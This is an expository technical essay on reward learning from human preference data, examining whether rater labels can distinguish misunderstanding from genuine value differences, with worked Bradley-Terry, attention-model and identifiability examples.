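# Separating Rater Misunderstanding from Genuine Value Differences in Preference Data

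## What a rater's choice is taken to measure

Preference data record which of two AI answers to the same question a rater judged better. Each recorded choice is called a label, and developers of language models collect many thousands of labels to guide further training. Raters often disagree, sometimes because they want different things from an answer and sometimes because a rater has missed a mistake, misread a passage or interpreted the instructions in their own way. A label records only A or B, so it doesn't show which of these reasons led to the choice. Whether the data can reveal the reason, and what extra data would help, is a question for statistics and econometrics as much as for machine learning.

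### From labels to a reward model

The usual training process is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to imitate answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons, since most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score that should predict the raters' choices. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for changing it too much. The raters have no part in this last stage, so a mistake in what the reward model learned from their labels directly affects the language model's behaviour.

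Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is a random-utility model. Each answer has a utility for the rater, with a fixed part and a random part, and the rater picks whichever answer has the higher total at that moment. The fixed part is the score, written r. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

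P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In other words, the log odds of choosing A equal r_A − r_B. (The log odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B.)

Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A. The odds are 60/40, or 1.5, so A's score must exceed B's by the logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405. If 90 had chosen A, the gap would be about 2.2. Scores of 0.405 and 0 fit the 60/40 split as well as scores of 10.405 and 10, because pairwise choices reveal only the difference between scores. With many pairs and answers, training searches for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable.

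The random part absorbs slips, moods and, once developers pool labels from many people, differences between those people. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved that reward training recovers a rater's underlying preferences if the rater chooses by this formula, which psychologists call the Luce choice rule. They consider it an empirical question whether raters do. When raters don't, training still yields scores, but those scores are no longer guaranteed to reflect the rater's underlying preferences. They call this mismatch "annotator misspecification".

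### Attention and defaults

A slightly wider equation makes room for raters who do not take everything in. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposes

log odds of choosing A = η + βΔ

The value gap Δ (delta) is how much better A is than B by the rater's own values after full understanding; it is negative when B is better. The attention multiplier β (beta) is how strongly that gap affects the choice. It cannot be negative, and at zero the gap has no effect. The default η (eta) is a pull towards one answer caused by something other than the value gap, such as the answer's position on the screen, length or confident tone. Bradley–Terry is the special case with no default and the same β for every comparison.

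Xing defines the gap slightly differently, using the criterion that whoever commissioned the labels wants the rater to apply. The rater's own values are a better standard for separating misunderstanding from value differences, because under Xing's definition a rater who understands both answers perfectly but knowingly departs from the commissioner's criterion would appear to be making an error.

Xing presents the equation as motivated by, but not strictly derived from, the economics of rational inattention. In that theory, attention is limited and people direct it where they expect it to be most useful, and β is the inverse of the cost of information. Xing also found direct evidence that β varies between people by reanalysing an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The true difference between the bars' distances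 from the target was known on every trial, and the strength of its effect on choices ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people, a factor of six. That range reflects effort and eyesight as well as attention, and judging bars is different from judging prose, but judgements of tax advice probably vary at least as much.

The 60–40 split can now be explained in several ways. With β = 1 and no default, a gap of 0.405 produces it, meaning that the rater reads carefully and finds A slightly better. If β is only 0.1, a gap ten times as large produces the same split. With β = 0 and a default of 0.405, the split is again the same, but the gap has no effect on the label, so B could be far better. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", but a standard reward model treats both as near-ties.

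### Misunderstanding and value difference

Suppose a rater compares two answers to a tax question and picks A, which is confident but contains a hidden error, over B, which is cautious and correct. A misunderstanding is a failure to grasp the answers or the instructions that changes the choice a rater's own values would otherwise produce. If she would have picked B had she understood both answers and the instructions, her label records a misunderstanding. If she would still have picked A, because she wants a decisive answer and can live with the mistake, the label accurately records her values, even if she never noticed the error. Two raters have a value difference if they would still disagree after both had fully understood. Both definitions depend on a choice that nobody has observed, which causes most of the difficulty.

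Failures of understanding take several forms, which show up differently in the data. One is transient error, a slip that varies from one occasion to the next, such as a click on the wrong button. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a likely case in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. When a reply merely repeated the user's words, one person rated it 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.

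An overlooked flaw is one the rater would have counted against the answer had she noticed it. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a rater rescored some pictures after six months. Most scores changed little, but several fell because the rater looked more closely and noticed errors such as a wrongly drawn guide dog or a stray blindfold. Careful reading seems to matter for text as well. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, though raters who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed more. A rater may overlook a flaw once and catch it the next day, or she may miss it every time because it concerns a tax rule she doesn't know.

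A rater with a stable misreading of content notices the passage but misunderstands it in the same way each time. For example, a rater who thinks a tax credit and a tax deduction are the same thing will misjudge every answer that depends on the distinction. Repeating the comparisons will not reveal her mistake, because her choices will be consistent.

A rater who misreads the instructions can also pass any consistency check, provided she applies her reading faithfully. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. These different readings are hard to tell apart from differences in values, and the distinction depends on the guidelines. A rater has misunderstood if the guidelines define "helpful" as factually informative and she missed that. If they leave the word open, she cannot misread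 it, and her choice to reward comfort reflects her values.

### Three worlds behind one split

Suppose now that 100 raters compare the two tax answers and 60 choose A. At least three different worlds could lie behind that figure.

| | What the raters value | What they notice | Terms of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | All value accuracy | 60 always miss the error, 40 see it | For the 60, β is near zero and a strong default favours A; for the 40, β is high and Δ favours B |
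| World 2 | 60 prefer decisiveness, 40 prefer accuracy | All see the error | β is high for everyone; Δ favours A for the 60 and B for the 40 |
| World 3 | All alike | All alike | Every rater has log odds of 0.405 and picks A with probability 0.6 |

In World 1, the 60 raters think both answers are sound and choose the one that sounds more confident. The equation has no separate term for a false belief. Since β cannot be negative, a rater who reliably picks the answer she would reject on full understanding must have a default strong enough to outweigh whatever part of the value gap affects her choice. Read literally, Bradley–Terry describes World 3, where each person's choice is partly random. The model does not specify whether that randomness comes from carelessness or a wavering preference.

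Real data contain similar pairs. Liu and colleagues cite one from PRISM in which a user asked who the South African president is. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and noted that positions change and the user should check. The rater chose the second answer, but a rater who did not follow South African politics would have had little except tone to judge by.

A developer should respond differently in each world. In World 1 the labels are wrong by the raters' own standards, and the developer should correct them by pointing out the error, allowing more time or finding raters who know tax law. Training on the uncorrected labels gives the mistaken answer a lead of 0.405 and so rewards the language model for sounding sure. In World 2 no rater needs correcting, so the developer has to represent both groups, perhaps by adapting answers to the user, or decide openly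 whose preference prevails. In World 3 the developer can reasonably average over more labels and accept that the answers are close.

Much of the literature separates rater error from genuine difference in roughly this way. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, hold that training, clearer guidelines and better interfaces can reduce errors such as misread instructions, but that legitimate variation between people should stay in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues would fix the survey instrument when raters read the criteria differently and personalize when raters' values differ. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, list the options as denoising, personalizing, and asking further or abstaining. They prove that it is not possible in general to tell which option is warranted from anonymous A-or-B labels alone.

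If a developer takes World 1 for World 2, the system learns to produce errors as if some people preferred them. The opposite mistake discards people's actual views, possibly many of them. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge three answers to each of 107 locally relevant prompts. Three people judged each prompt, and they did not have to pick a winner. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the answers were each accepted by at least two of the three judges. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence, where 1957 is right for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for the formation of Malaysia. A reward model that keeps a single winner would treat one of those answers as worse.

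### Sorting disagreements by reading them

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) read cases where raters disagreed to find out why. The work dates from 2024 and is still the standard count. It used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters who scored each answer from 1 to 5. In about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters disagreed about the better answer and at least one of them felt more than a slight preference. Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of these disagreements into ten categories in four classes.

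| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
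| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their figures are good evidence that not all disagreement is random noise, but weaker evidence of how much comes from misunderstanding.

One reason is uncertainty. The team built the categories from 100 cases per dataset, and three members then labelled 50 new cases from each. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 means chance and 1 means perfect), was 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other. Many cases had several causes, so the categories' shares add up to about 160% in each dataset, and each share includes disagreements that other categories also help explain.

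A deeper problem is that the 14% and 24% for the errors class mix misunderstandings with what may well be value differences. The 2024 workshop version of *Diverging Preferences* called this class "Genuine Errors", which sounds like errors by raters, but it covers errors in the answers, such as hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues note that these can be difficult to detect and that raters may perceive their impact differently. Missing an error is a misunderstanding, while judging its impact differently may well reflect different values. Xu and colleagues later cited the study as showing that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of cases, which the categories cannot support. The other classes also mix the two. A rater who picks the longer answer may enjoy detail, or she may take length as a sign that somebody checked the facts. Someone reading the tax example would put it in the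 errors class in both World 1 and World 2, because each answer's text is the same in both worlds.

Newer counts draw on what raters wrote or said about their choices. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a keyword search of raters' written justifications found terms related to correctness in 49.4% and to verbosity in 31.2%. The search covered choices in general, not just disputed ones, and a World 1 rater who praises the wrong tax answer as "accurate" would count towards the 49.4%. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxicity labels, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers they accepted as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question, and they judged most of the remaining disagreements to be subjective. Ghafouri and colleagues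 sorted 44 cases in PRISM and attributed only 4 to measurement faults, but in those cases single raters contradicted themselves, so the count is weak evidence about disagreement between people.

*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of how well chatbot answers suit an Arabic-speaking audience, is the closest recent parallel to Zhang and colleagues' exercise. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 and explained why. The researchers read the explanations for the 50 most disputed answers, all of which had received both a 1 and a 5. Most often, the raters held incompatible ideas of what makes an answer culturally appropriate, and the researchers found few careless ratings. Some raters wanted even-handed coverage of a charged topic, while others wanted an explicit Arab–Islamic position.

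One case looks much more like World 1. The question was whether a man can marry two women at the same time, and the response implied a limit of two wives, though the Qur'an permits up to four. Two raters caught the error and rated the response 1. The third rated it 5 and wrote only that it suits Islamic culture. The researchers attribute this to differences in religious expertise, probably correctly. But the third rater could have written the same comment after seeing the error and thinking it minor.

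## Why single labels cannot separate misunderstanding from values

A rater's comment does not always explain her choice, and many preference datasets have no comments. They contain only A-or-B labels, often with no record of which rater gave each one. Researchers in machine learning and economics have proved that more labels or a better model cannot make up for the missing reasons. Each proof constructs two explanations that predict exactly the same data. Econometricians call such explanations observationally equivalent, and no analysis of those data can show which one is correct.

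### What anonymous labels reveal

Saravanan and colleagues studied labels that don't identify the rater. In their model, each rater has a stable type, which covers anything lasting about her, including her values, her taste in style and her reading of the task. For each comparison, she favours answer A, favours answer B or has no strict preference, with probabilities that depend on her type. She may have no strict preference because the answers seem equal, because she can't compare them or because she would rather not choose. The interface requires a choice, so in the model she picks either answer with equal probability.

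Three numbers then describe a comparison:

- The mean direction μ (mu) is the share of responses that favour A minus the share that favour B.
- The no-preference share α (alpha) is the share of responses that favour neither.
- Persistent disagreement τ (tau) is the variance, across raters, of each rater's own mean direction. A rater who always favours A has a mean direction of 1, and one who always favours B has −1.

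The probability that a label says A is (1 + μ)/2, so a 60–40 split means that μ is 0.2. Anonymous labels therefore identify μ. They leave τ and α free to take any non-negative values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Both limits hold because a rater who has no preference with probability a favours A or B with probability 1 − a, so her mean direction m is at most 1 − a from zero. Averaging over raters gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α, which limits α. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is at most |m|, so the average of m² is at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² from that average gives τ, so τ is at most 1 − α − μ².

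Saravanan and colleagues also showed that every permitted combination can occur. They got the lowest τ by making all raters alike, and the highest by dividing raters into those who always favour A, those who always favour B and those who never have a preference. Mixing these two populations in different proportions gives every value in between.

In the tax example, μ is 0.2. If no rater lacks a preference, τ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. In World 3, everyone picks A with probability 0.6, so every rater has the same mean direction and τ is 0. In Worlds 1 and 2, if each rater would choose the same way every time, 60 raters have a mean direction of 1 and 40 have −1, so τ is 1 − 0.04, or 0.96. The same labels also fit a world in which only 20 raters favour A and the other 80 toss coins, giving A another 40 votes. There, α is 0.8 and τ is 0.16.

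Collecting more labels does not help. The labels have the same distribution in World 2 and World 3, so any test that uses them to decide between the two returns World 2 equally often in both. If a test returns World 2 in 70% of cases, it is wrong 30% of the time when World 2 is true and 70% of the time when World 3 is true. Whatever the percentage, the error rate is 50% or more in at least one world. Anonymous labels on other comparisons don't help either, because the model does not restrict how a rater's responses to different comparisons relate. In simulations that Saravanan and colleagues built from the theorem, a rule for choosing between denoising, personalizing and asking further stayed near chance with 512 anonymous labels per comparison.

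The fair coin assumption may fail, because real raters with no preference may click whichever answer comes first. The labels then no longer identify even μ. Suppose 50 of the 100 raters have no preference and all click A because it comes first, while 10 prefer A and 40 prefer B. A wins 60–40, although the raters with a preference favour B by four to one.

A more serious difficulty in finding misunderstandings is that Worlds 1 and 2 have the same μ, α and τ. Persistent disagreement includes every stable difference between raters, and Saravanan and colleagues point out that both values and hidden interpretations of the task can produce it. Asking raters the same question again would reveal τ, and letting them answer "no preference" would reveal α. A developer who did both could rule out World 3, but still wouldn't know whether the 60 raters who chose A had missed the error or accepted it.

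### Any set of values fits the labels

Xing's equation, in which the log odds of choosing A are η + βΔ, can at least express the difference between Worlds 1 and 2. The trouble is that a comparison supplies one number, the log odds, and the equation has three unknowns. Xing's Proposition 3 turns this into a general result. Take any scores for the answers, and any attention multipliers that are zero or above. For each comparison, set the default to

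η = observed log odds − β × (score of A − score of B)

The equation now reproduces the data exactly, even if the scores are random or the reverse of what the raters want. This holds for any number of answers and comparisons, because each comparison has its own default, which can be set to make up for any mismatch between the scores and the data.

Here are four accounts of the tax comparison. All of them give log odds of 0.405, and so a 60% share for A.

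| Account | β | Δ | η | Information about Δ per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better and raters see it clearly | 1 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.24 |
| A is much better but raters see it dimly | 0.1 | 4.05 | 0 | 0.0024 |
| B is much better, raters see it dimly, and A sounds more confident | 0.1 | −4.05 | 0.81 | 0.0024 |
| Raters do not see the difference | 0 | Any value | 0.405 | 0 |

The same arithmetic applies to a single rater, so knowing who gave each label and how consistently she chooses is not enough to separate misunderstanding from values. One of the 60 raters in World 2 sees both answers clearly (β = 1), prefers A by a wide margin (Δ = 5) and has no default, so she picks A 99.3% of the time. Her counterpart in World 1 misses the error (β = 0) but has a default of 5 towards the confident answer, so she also picks A 99.3% of the time, though she might prefer B by a margin of 5 if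 she fully understood both answers.

One way to restrict the model is to rule out defaults. The answer that most raters choose must then be the better one, because β cannot be negative. The data still don't determine the size of the gap, since a smaller β can always offset a larger gap. If raters split evenly, the data don't determine which answer is better either, because β may be zero.

This restriction is a serious problem for anyone looking for misunderstandings, because the equation cannot describe the 60 raters in World 1 without a default. Ruling out defaults means assuming that misunderstanding can weaken a preference but never reverse it. Bradley–Terry also fixes β, and it yields definite scores only because its assumptions rule out the other explanations.

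A Bayesian prior, an initial judgement about which values are likely, would also produce an answer. But when several combinations of value, attention and default predict the labels equally well, only the prior determines the choice among them. Xing concludes that neither a prior, nor a larger reward model, nor more labels of the same kind can by itself recover the raters' considered values.

### How much one label can contribute

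Proposition 5 describes the same problem in terms of Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of the data responds to a small change in an unknown quantity. More information permits a more precise estimate. If β and η are known and q is the probability of choosing A, one label's information about the value gap is

β² × q(1 − q)

For a 60–40 split, q(1 − q) is 0.24. With β = 1, a hundred labels estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.2. With β = 0.1, each label carries a hundredth of the information, so the standard error from a hundred labels rises to about 2. A developer would need 10,000 labels to get back to 0.2, even if they knew exactly how inattentive the raters were.

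In practice the developer doesn't know that. When β and Δ are both unknown, the information takes the form of a matrix:

| | Δ | β |
|---|---|---|
| **Δ** | q(1 − q)β² | q(1 − q)βΔ |
| **β** | q(1 − q)βΔ | q(1 − q)Δ² |

The product of the two diagonal entries equals the product of the other two, so the determinant is zero and the matrix has rank one. This means the probability of each label depends on the unknowns only through their product, βΔ. If the gap doubles and attention halves, the probability of every label stays the same. More labels on the same comparison multiply the matrix by a constant, which makes the estimate of βΔ more precise but leaves the rank at one. Adding η as a third unknown makes the matrix larger, but its rank is still one.

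This undermines a common rule of thumb for spending a labelling budget, which is to collect more labels where the split is close to even because a label is most informative there under Bradley–Terry. If β is zero and there is no default, the split is also even, but each label is a coin toss unrelated to the value gap. Xing also derived a minimum number of labels for the simpler task of deciding which answer is better. Suppose the gap is 1 in one direction or the other, the developer knows β, there is no default and the risk of error must stay below 5%. The bound is then 4 labels for β = 1 and 325 for β = 0.1, while no number of labels is enough for β = 0.

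### Differing tastes or differing attention

Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, found a similar ambiguity with a much stricter model of attention and much richer data. This helps answer the objection that Xing's model is too loose because having a separate default and multiplier for every comparison lets it fit anything. In Patel's setting, consumers decide whether to buy a good at a given price or go without, which is free and which everyone considers. The economist observes the share of consumers who buy at every possible price.

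Under one explanation, consumers differ in taste. All of them consider the good, and each buys it if the price is below the most she would pay. Their utility is quasi-linear, meaning it rises at a constant rate with leftover money, so income does not affect the decision.

In the rival explanation, all consumers have the same preferences but differ in attention. Each has a price threshold and considers the good only if its price is below that threshold, like a shopper who filters search results by price. If she considers the good, she buys it whenever it is worth more to her than it costs.

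Patel proved that any data that fit the quasi-linear model of differing tastes also fit the model of differing attention. The proof relabels the highest prices that consumers would pay in the taste model as attention thresholds. It then gives everyone a valuation at the top of that range, so that everybody who considers the good buys it. The two populations therefore buy in the same proportions at every price.

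In Patel's example, the most that consumers would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $3, so two-thirds of them buy at $1 and one-third at $2. The same shares would buy at every price if the good were worth $3 to everyone and attention thresholds were spread evenly between $0 and $3.

The two explanations imply different amounts of harm from a price rise. When the price goes from $1 to $2, a third of consumers stop buying. If tastes differ, the good was worth between $1 and $2 to each of them, so each loses less than $1. If attention differs, the good was worth at least $3 to each of them, so each loses at least $2 by no longer noticing it. The $3 is a minimum because nobody buys above that price, and the reason could be that nobody looks. Averaged over all consumers, including those who keep buying and those who never did, the loss is $0.50 if tastes differ and at least $1 if attention differs.

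Patel's theorem covers only a choice between two options by people with the same income, at prices that are small compared with that income. It also works in one direction only. The attention model can produce a sudden drop in sales, for instance when all the fully attentive buyers leave at the one price where the good stops being worth it, whereas the quasi-linear model requires sales to change smoothly with price. A sudden drop would therefore be evidence against differing tastes of this kind, but no pattern of sales could support differing tastes over differing attention. Patel also mentions a more general result from earlier work, that a model with one fixed preference and random attention reproduces every random-utility model.

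Raters do not pay for answers, but length could take the place of price. Suppose a developer gradually pads answer A without changing its content, and the share of raters who choose it falls smoothly from 100% to zero. Raters may differ in how much padding they tolerate, or they may all value the content equally but stop reading at different points and choose B when they do. Patel's construction applies directly, with reading limits in place of price thresholds. The developer should offer different lengths to different users if their tolerance for padding differs, but should help people find the content if they are giving up before they reach it.

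### Splitting behaviour into goals and mistakes

The most general negative result comes from research on inferring people's goals from their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) described a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which represents how she turns wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. A rater's planner would cover how she reads, what she overlooks and how she understands the instructions. A reward function and a planner fit a person if together they produce her behaviour.

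Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even if an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They then considered three absurd explanations, which for a rater would run as follows:

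- She wants nothing, and her planner just makes the choices she makes.
- She wants to make exactly those choices for their own sake, and plans perfectly.
- She wants to avoid exactly those choices, and her planner always picks what she wants least.

Each of these takes only a short program once the behaviour is available. Running the planner on the reward function produces that behaviour for any pair that fits, including the true one. The absurd explanations therefore cannot be much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds little length. A rater who hates accuracy and usually fails to avoid it behaves identically to one who values accuracy and usually recognizes it, and her program needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

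These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has a one-character name, but the explanation would then be short only because of the choice of language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is well above the minimum length. They argue that it would have to specify the size of each bias, and that people's views of what is irrational vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. This part of the argument is weaker, because a person's behaviour is complicated too, and a sensible account of her mind, though complicated, might be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, the absurd explanations and the reversed one would be only slightly longer.

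One of their examples closely resembles the tax case. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one possible hand beats hers. She calls. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confident play that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her action is the same in both cases, even though her goals and beliefs are opposite.

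Seeing what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards is good evidence about her goals, as is showing raters the tax error and seeing who switches. But to learn her goals this way, an observer must assume that seeing the cards corrects her beliefs and does not change her goals. The observer in the theorem already knows what Alice would do after seeing the cards, and the proof still holds because a planner can respond to the cards in any way.

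### Assumptions that can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that preferences can be known. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that go beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them, with enough data, would determine the rest.

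It is uncertain how few labelled examples an algorithm would need to tell biases from preferences. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong described an optimistic and a pessimistic case. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples are enough to teach an algorithm what a bias is, and it can then learn more from psychology papers and fiction. An example might be anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for this. Armstrong considers anchoring formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias, so examples of one bias may teach little about another. In that case, a more intelligent algorithm would not solve the problem, because the categories are poorly separated.

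Misunderstanding and values should be easier to separate in preference data than in this general problem, at least for factual mistakes, because a developer need not divide a whole mind into goals and biases. For the tax answers, it may be enough to assume that a rater picks the answer she wants once she has seen the error and understands what it would cost, and few people would dispute that assumption. Questions of tone or cultural fit are closer to Armstrong's pessimistic case, because explaining an answer to a rater may also change what she wants from it.

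Economists face the same choice of assumptions. According to Patel, applied work on limited attention typically relies on extra data, such as surveys of which brands people know, on experiments that let researchers observe rational choices, or on exclusion restrictions. An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some feature affects attention or value but not both. Similar options exist for preference data:

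| Extra evidence | What it could help to separate | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The same rater judges the same pair again | Transient error from stable disagreement | She answers afresh and has not changed in between |
| A "no preference" option | Real preferences from forced guesses | Raters use the option when it applies |
| Many comparisons by each identified rater | Reliable raters from unreliable ones | Reliability carries over between comparisons, and raters share a standard |
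| A change in something irrelevant to value, such as the order of the answers | Defaults from preferences | The change affects attention or defaults only |
| An explanation of the error, or more time to read | Misunderstandings from value differences | The help improves understanding without changing values |
| Questions with a known answer | Raters who can spot such errors from raters who cannot | Performance on the test carries over to the real comparisons |
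| Response times, ratings on a fixed scale or stated reasons | Close calls from hidden differences | These signals have a known relation to values or understanding |

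## What a standard reward model learns from mixed labels

A developer who has none of this extra evidence can still train a reward model that scores every answer. With only two answers, the scores reproduce the split between raters. Suppose 35 of the 60 raters who chose the confident tax answer A missed its error and would otherwise have chosen B, while the other 25 saw the error and didn't mind. A Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead by 0.405, as it does in all three worlds. If everyone had understood both answers, 75 of the 100 raters would have chosen B, and B would lead by 1.10. Unlike models that estimate each rater's reliability, a standard fit gives a label based on a misreading the same weight as any other.

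With three or more answers, one set of scores has to match several win rates at once, and sometimes no set can.

### The closest fit to the win rates

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the win rate of each pair, which is the only information about preferences in anonymous labels. They prove that Bradley–Terry training fits scores so that their predicted probabilities come as close as possible to these win rates, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the information lost by using one probability in place of another. If some set of scores reproduces every win rate, training recovers it, given enough labels and a flexible enough model. Otherwise, training produces the closest approximation, and more labels don't remove the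 remaining error.

In a simulation with known scores, the learned scores converged as data accumulated even when the model was wrong, so convergence is not evidence that the model is right. One dataset followed the Bradley–Terry model. The other had the same best-fitting scores, but no scores could reproduce it. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first dataset, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second.

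### The cycle test

Xing gives an exact condition for when scores can reproduce the win rates: the log odds must sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds of A over B are r_A − r_B, so going from A to B to C and back to A gives

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, a single set of scores fits all the comparisons. Setting one answer's score to zero makes every other answer's score the sum of the log odds along any chain of comparisons that links the two. All chains give the same total, because two chains with different totals would form a loop with a nonzero sum. The test needs at least three answers to the same prompt, so a dataset with a single pair per prompt has no loops to check.

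Passing the test doesn't show that raters understood the answers. In Xing's equation, where the log odds are η + βΔ, if β is the same for every pair, the loops sum to zero when there are no defaults, but also when each answer has a fixed bonus, for instance for sounding confident. Suppose raters who fully understood the answers would value a confident but wrong one at 0 and a cautious, correct one at 1. If β is 1 and confidence adds a bonus of 2, raters choose the wrong answer with log odds of 1, or 73% of the time. The scores fit perfectly but rank the wrong answer above the correct one.

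### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

The test fails when attention varies between pairs. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to every rater, there are no defaults, and ε is a small positive number.

| Pair | Value gap Δ | Attention multiplier β | Observed log odds | Log odds in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
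| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

Something like this could happen if B and C set out the same tax calculation but C gets one figure wrong. The error is obvious when the two are side by side. A is better than both, but its different layout makes that hard to see.

The loop from A to B to C and back sums to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no scores reproduce these log odds. When log odds are small and raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit is approximately a least-squares fit. Set C's score to 0 and call the other two scores a and b. Training then minimizes

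(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε, so a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. Although most raters prefer A to B and A to C, B ranks first because its large margin over C raises its score above A's.

The reversal also occurs when ε is not tiny. At ε = 0.4, raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The exact fit then scores A at 0.98 and B at 1.11, so it predicts that raters choose A over B 47% of the time.

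The ranking also depends on how many labels the developer collects for each pair. The fit has to spread the discrepancy of 5ε over the three pairs, and a pair with more labels takes a smaller part of it. For small ε, A returns to first place once raters compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, even though nobody's choices have changed.

### Ranking by average win rate

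Differences in values can produce the same reversal. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, including the rater's identity, the criterion she applied and any irrationality in her choice. The paper proves that with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equal sampling of all pairs and a separate score for each answer.

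This is because, at the best fit, a small change to any one score brings no improvement. That is only true if the average win rate the model predicts for each answer equals the actual one. Since a higher score means a higher predicted average, the order of the scores must match the order of the average win rates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equality to the mathematician Zermelo, with Bradley and Terry among those who later rediscovered it.

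Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three groups of raters, who may all understand the answers perfectly:

| Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. B therefore ranks first by average win rate, with 65% against 60% for A and 25% for C. Yet A wins most of its comparisons with each of the other two, and its average value is 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C.

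These win rates are almost the same as those in Xing's example at ε = 0.4. Attention multipliers of 0.405, 0.203 and 2.197 would make them identical. Differences in values therefore fail the cycle test just as differences in attention do, and we cannot tell from the labels which one is responsible. But the cause affects how we should judge the ranking. If attention is the cause, putting B first is a mistake, because every rater would prefer A with full understanding. If values are the cause, B is a defensible compromise, because it is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40% of raters. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over polarizing ones, and that critics think this rewards blandness.

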